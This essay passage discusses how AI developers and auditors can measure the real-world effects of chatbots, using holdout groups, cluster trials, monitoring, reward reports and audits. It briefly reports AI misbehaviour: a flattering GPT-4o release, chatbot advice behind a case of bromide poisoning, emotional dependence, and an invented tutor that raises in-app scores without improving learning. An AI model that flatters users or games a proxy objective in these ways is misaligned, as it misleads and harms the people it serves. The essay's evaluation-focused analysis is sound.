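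Surrogates can work when researchers have enough earlier data to choose them well. Susan Athey and colleagues used people's employment in the first year and a half after a Californian job-training scheme to predict the scheme's effect on employment over nine years, and the prediction was close. A chatbot developer who wanted to do the same would need years of data on earlier users' lives, and would have to assume that the new model affects people as the old one did.

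### Staged release and holdout groups

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, compares them with the rest and gradually increases the share. She should choose the first users at random, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. For a chatbot with 500 million users, 1 per cent is five million people, so the sample sizes in the table are within reach. But the developer sees only what people do in the app. To compare rates of depression, she has to persuade tens of thousands of people in each group to answer questions or share their medical records.

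The comparison is also often too short. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o included plenty of users but measured their immediate reactions. A developer can run a longer comparison by keeping a random share of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for months or years. The music service Pandora ran a similar test of advertising, in which it randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear more or fewer advertisements for 21 months. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov found that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements over the whole period as a one-month test would have suggested.

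A holdout group, which keeps the old version, is harder to justify for a chatbot than for advertisements. If the new version is safer, the developer is withholding the improvement from the group, and if it is harmful, she is exposing everyone else to it while she waits for results. She will learn how the new version compares with the old one, but very little about how her users would have fared without chatbots, because people in the group still have one and can also use a competitor's.

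All these comparisons assume that what one person receives doesn't affect anyone else. The app developers who took users from each other broke this assumption, which made a tool look better than it was. Breaking it can also make a harmful system look harmless. For example, a school might give half its pupils a chatbot. If they used it to write their essays and teachers stopped setting essays for everyone as a result, both halves would learn less, and the trial would show no difference between them.

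Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole schools or towns. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did so with a French programme that helped educated young people look for work. They varied the share of jobseekers offered help across 235 areas, from none to all. People who received help found stable jobs more often, but partly at the expense of jobseekers in the same area who received none.

Assigning whole schools instead of individual pupils requires a much larger trial, because pupils at one school resemble each other. If each school has m pupils and the correlation between two pupils at the same school is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.02, that is 11 times as many. A trial that needed 390 pupils in each group now needs about 4,300, or nine schools per group. And if chatbots reduce what translators earn all over the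 world, there is no unaffected town to use as a comparison group.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring is quicker than a trial and can reveal problems that nobody planned to measure. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. The people who post there aren't typical users, so the posts can't show how common the problem is, but a developer monitoring the forum could have started a trial months before the news coverage.

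Monitoring by itself has no comparison group. It gives the strongest evidence that a system caused a change when the change is abrupt and comes just after an update, since few other causes would act on the same day. A problem that grows by 2 per cent a month is much harder to attribute to the system.

Incident reports work best for harms that are otherwise very rare. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a letter to *The Lancet* about severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The defects were so unusual that a few cases were enough to raise the alarm. The painkiller Vioxx, in contrast, caused heart attacks, which are common among older people, so a doctor with one such patient had little reason to blame the drug. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial with about 2,600 people, in which 46 of those on Vioxx and 26 of those on a placebo had a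 heart attack, stroke or similar event.

AI systems can cause both kinds of harm. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a man with bromide poisoning, now a very rare condition, who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. One case report was enough to make the connection plausible. But if chatbots make lonely people slightly lonelier, nobody will file a report, and only a comparison between groups can show the effect.

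People also report very few of the incidents they could. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects from medicines went unreported. Laws can require companies to report incidents, but mostly extreme ones. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It doesn't require them to report that a chatbot is encouraging thousands of people to quarrel with their families.

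### Recording what an objective was meant to do

When monitoring or a trial reveals a problem, the developer has to decide whether the specification was wrong or the system failed to follow it. She can tell only if somebody recorded what the objective was supposed to achieve. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for recording this. The designers state what the system optimises, why they chose that objective, what they expect from it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. They update the document as they learn what the system does in use. The paper includes an example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The table gives invented entries for the mathematics tutor.

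| Entry | The mathematics tutor |
|---|---|
| Objective | Replies that raters prefer |
| Alternative considered | Marks on a test a month later, rejected as too slow |
| Expected effect | After a term, pupils solve more fraction problems unaided |
| Evidence against the objective | Pupils do better with the tutor, but no better without it |
| What happened | Scores in the app rose by a fifth, and unaided test marks did not change |
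| Revision | Raters now see whether the pupil solved the next problem alone |

Model cards, a more common type of documentation, describe a model at one point in time. Gilbert and colleagues think a series of model cards would not be enough, because they wouldn't explain why the designers chose an objective or how the system's use had since changed its effects. Once the expected effect is in writing, a company also can't quietly decide after a disappointing term that it had wanted higher scores in the app all along. But the company writes the report itself, and its lawyers may object to a document that lists the company's mistaken assumptions.

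Guidance on AI agents calls a related idea "validated deployment". Under this approach, the developer and the customer should set release criteria based on how much the agent can do by itself and how sensitive its work is, and check them again as it operates. For example, Amazon's cloud business recommends starting agents under mandatory human oversight and automatically reducing their autonomy after a security problem. Some of this guidance refers to validating an agent's capabilities and controls against its specification, which Boehm would have called verification.

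*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposed judging a system by the range of outcomes its decisions might lead to over time. A computer simulates many possible futures, varying both the circumstances and the values used to judge the results. An evaluator then calculates the average result, the probability that the system breaks a constraint, and the average loss in the worst cases. The system may act only if the last two are below limits that people have set.

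For example, an agent that pays bills might be run in two ways, each simulated 1,000 times. The first gains 10 in 990 simulations and loses 400 in the other ten, for an average gain of 5.9. The second always gains 5. The first is better on average, but if the loss in the worst 1 per cent of simulations may not exceed 50, only the second is allowed.

This is a sensible way to handle rare disasters, and Duffey admits that setting the limits is a value judgement. But the futures are simulated, so they leave out whatever the designers didn't think of. Smith made the same objection to testing a missile-warning system in a simulator. The method would be more convincing if its probabilities came from trials and monitoring.

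### What audits test

An auditor compares a company or system with a standard, so the value of the audit depends on who chose the standard. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify the wrong objective. Their example is a health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. They call this danger "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, the system meets the target, and the choice is presented to the public with an auditor's approval.

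Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They argue that the system's objective is already a policy choice, and that an audit can at least identify who made it. This is their reply to the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others, though they accept that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts. Under their proposal, a hospital would have had to explain in writing why cost was a fair measure of need.

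A good argument for narrower audits is that regulators can enforce them, whereas they could not fine a company for failing to "serve society". New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor examine certain hiring software for bias. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An inspector can easily check whether an employer has published this number.

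But the ratio doesn't show whether the software chooses good workers. A program that picked applicants at random would get almost perfect results. Enforcement has also been weaker than the argument implies. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

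The promises that AI companies made in September 2026 mostly concern their internal operations. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and it isn't legally enforceable. An auditor who examines internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures. That is useful, because a company without working controls can't keep its other promises, but it is verification rather than validation.

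Anthropic also committed that month to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could examine a model before release and catch failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. But they would need evidence from outside the company to learn how the model affects people's friendships or schoolwork.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, including to people's mental wellbeing, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check every year whether they have done so. The auditors have to decide only whether the company looked for harm properly and acted on what it found, not whether the platform is good for society. A platform that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

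Lawmakers could apply the same approach to trials of AI systems. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of most drug trials to register them publicly, including the main outcome they will measure, and to report the results. An auditor could check whether an AI developer had registered its trial, kept its comparison group and reported the results for the outcome it had named, even if they were embarrassing. The developer could still name an easy outcome, such as how people feel after one conversation, unless someone else had a say in the choice.
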